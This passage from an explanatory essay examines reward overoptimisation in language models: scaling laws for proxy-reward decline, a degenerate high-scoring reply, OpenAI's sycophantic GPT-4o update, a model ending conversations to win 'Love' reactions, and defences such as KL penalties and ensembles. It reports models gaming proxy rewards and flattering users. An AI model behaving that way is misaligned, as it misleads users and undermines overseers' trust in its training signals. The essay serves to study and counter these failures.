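where α and β depend on the proxy. α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. For the best of n replies, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain reaches its maximum of 1.0 at d = 2, which means choosing from about 147 replies. At 60,000 replies it is down to 0.66. The researchers had fitted the first formula to data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

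Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline and raised the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Random error alone would not produce a decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

expected rise in quality = rise in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

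The fraction of any rise in the score that is real equals the square of the correlation between score and quality. For a correlation of 0.623, as in the Baidu experiment, that fraction would be 39%, and quality would never fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did see quality fall, so their proxies must also have had errors of another kind, like the copies in the example at the start.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes a reply from the far end of such a curve. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, the model repeats "ensure compliance and ensure trust and credibility". The reply has a proxy score of 7.1 and a gold score of −0.9.

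How much harm a scoring error does depends on which replies it favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which adds the same constant to every score gets every score wrong but still picks the best reply. It also cites an analysis in which quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer cannot tell from a correlation with human ratings which of these to expect.

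The same problem occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for the length of replies did not help and may have made the problem worse.

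The latest work asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simplified assumptions

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of all possible replies that suit a given message. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so the data cannot identify a good reply outside that set. The best of m random draws from a bell-shaped distribution is only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, and the gain therefore grows very slowly with more data.

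The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

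The formula also suggests that K should grow in step with ln M. For selection, this means that doubling the number of comparisons justifies choosing from about twice as many candidates. These laws all rely on a language model as a stand-in for people, and Aouad and colleagues suggest testing them with real human preferences next.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

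OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training reward as a weighted set of signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which can favour answers that agree with the user. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

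Adding a signal to a weighted sum usually reduces the influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI has not published the weights or any measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

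In AutoJudge's case, people could see at once that the high-scoring dialogues were bad. Here the reward agreed with users' ratings, but the ratings didn't reflect the problem, because someone who enjoys an answer may give it a thumbs-up even if it encourages a bad decision.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested a similar signal in a live product. Its reward included a prediction of whether the user would leave a "Love" reaction, and the weight on that prediction was zero, moderate or heavy depending on the version. Each version answered at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but the most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

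In a later case at OpenAI, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures, and mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the overuse spread to the other modes during training. OpenAI removed the signal, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it overused goblins too.

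### How well the defences work

Bao and colleagues froze their chatbot's decoder, which resembles selecting from finished replies, where AutoJudge also worked. Freezing protects only the frozen part. A chatbot can still bring up facts at odd moments if the reward doesn't penalize this, and freezing the decoder also prevents the writing from improving.

A penalty for moving away from the original model is more flexible. Among the chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained on their composite reward, the better of the penalised versions had a total rating of 12.18, compared with 8.70 for the unpenalised one, but the original model had 16.03 before this training. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that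 this may depend on their settings. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

Stopping early requires knowing when quality peaks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that first trains without a penalty and compares the proxy score with a gold model's score to find the point where quality starts to fall. It then trains only until the proxy score reaches its value at that point. Without a gold model, people would have to supply the ratings.

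*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead trains a model to match the scores of human-written examples. Deriu and colleagues' results suggest this would help with USR's language model, which gave human replies 0.27 and the fixed reply 0.85, because training a chatbot to score 0.27 would not favor the fixed reply. But USR's retrieval network gave both human replies and copied text 0.93, so a chatbot could match the human score by copying.

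Several scorers are safer than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose two metrics each overrate one reply in 1,000, independently, and a program uses the lower of the two scores. Both metrics overrate only one reply in a million, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates gets too high a score falls from 63% with one metric to 0.1% with two. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies this idea to reward models.

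Independent metrics are hard to find, though. Five of the six metrics that Deriu and colleagues tested gave high scores to copied text. The exception was ATT, but on PersonaChat it also gave human replies scores near zero. A stronger scorer may be a better check than another weak one. The tricks that worked on Qwen were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody trained a model against Claude to see whether it would find new tricks.

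The most direct check is to collect fresh human ratings of the optimised chatbot. Such ratings revealed the problem in Jaques and colleagues' experiment even though users' laughter and mood had improved, and in Gandhi and colleagues' even though the judge's reward had risen. They can also be used to train a reward model on replies that are new to it, but one round may not be enough, because further training of the chatbot can produce new kinds of bad reply. Adding artificial bad examples did not stabilise AutoJudge, and the paper does not report trying human ratings of the replies produced during training.

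The question raters are asked also matters. OpenAI collected new reactions to its update from users, who judged whether they liked the answers, and those reactions supported releasing it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.
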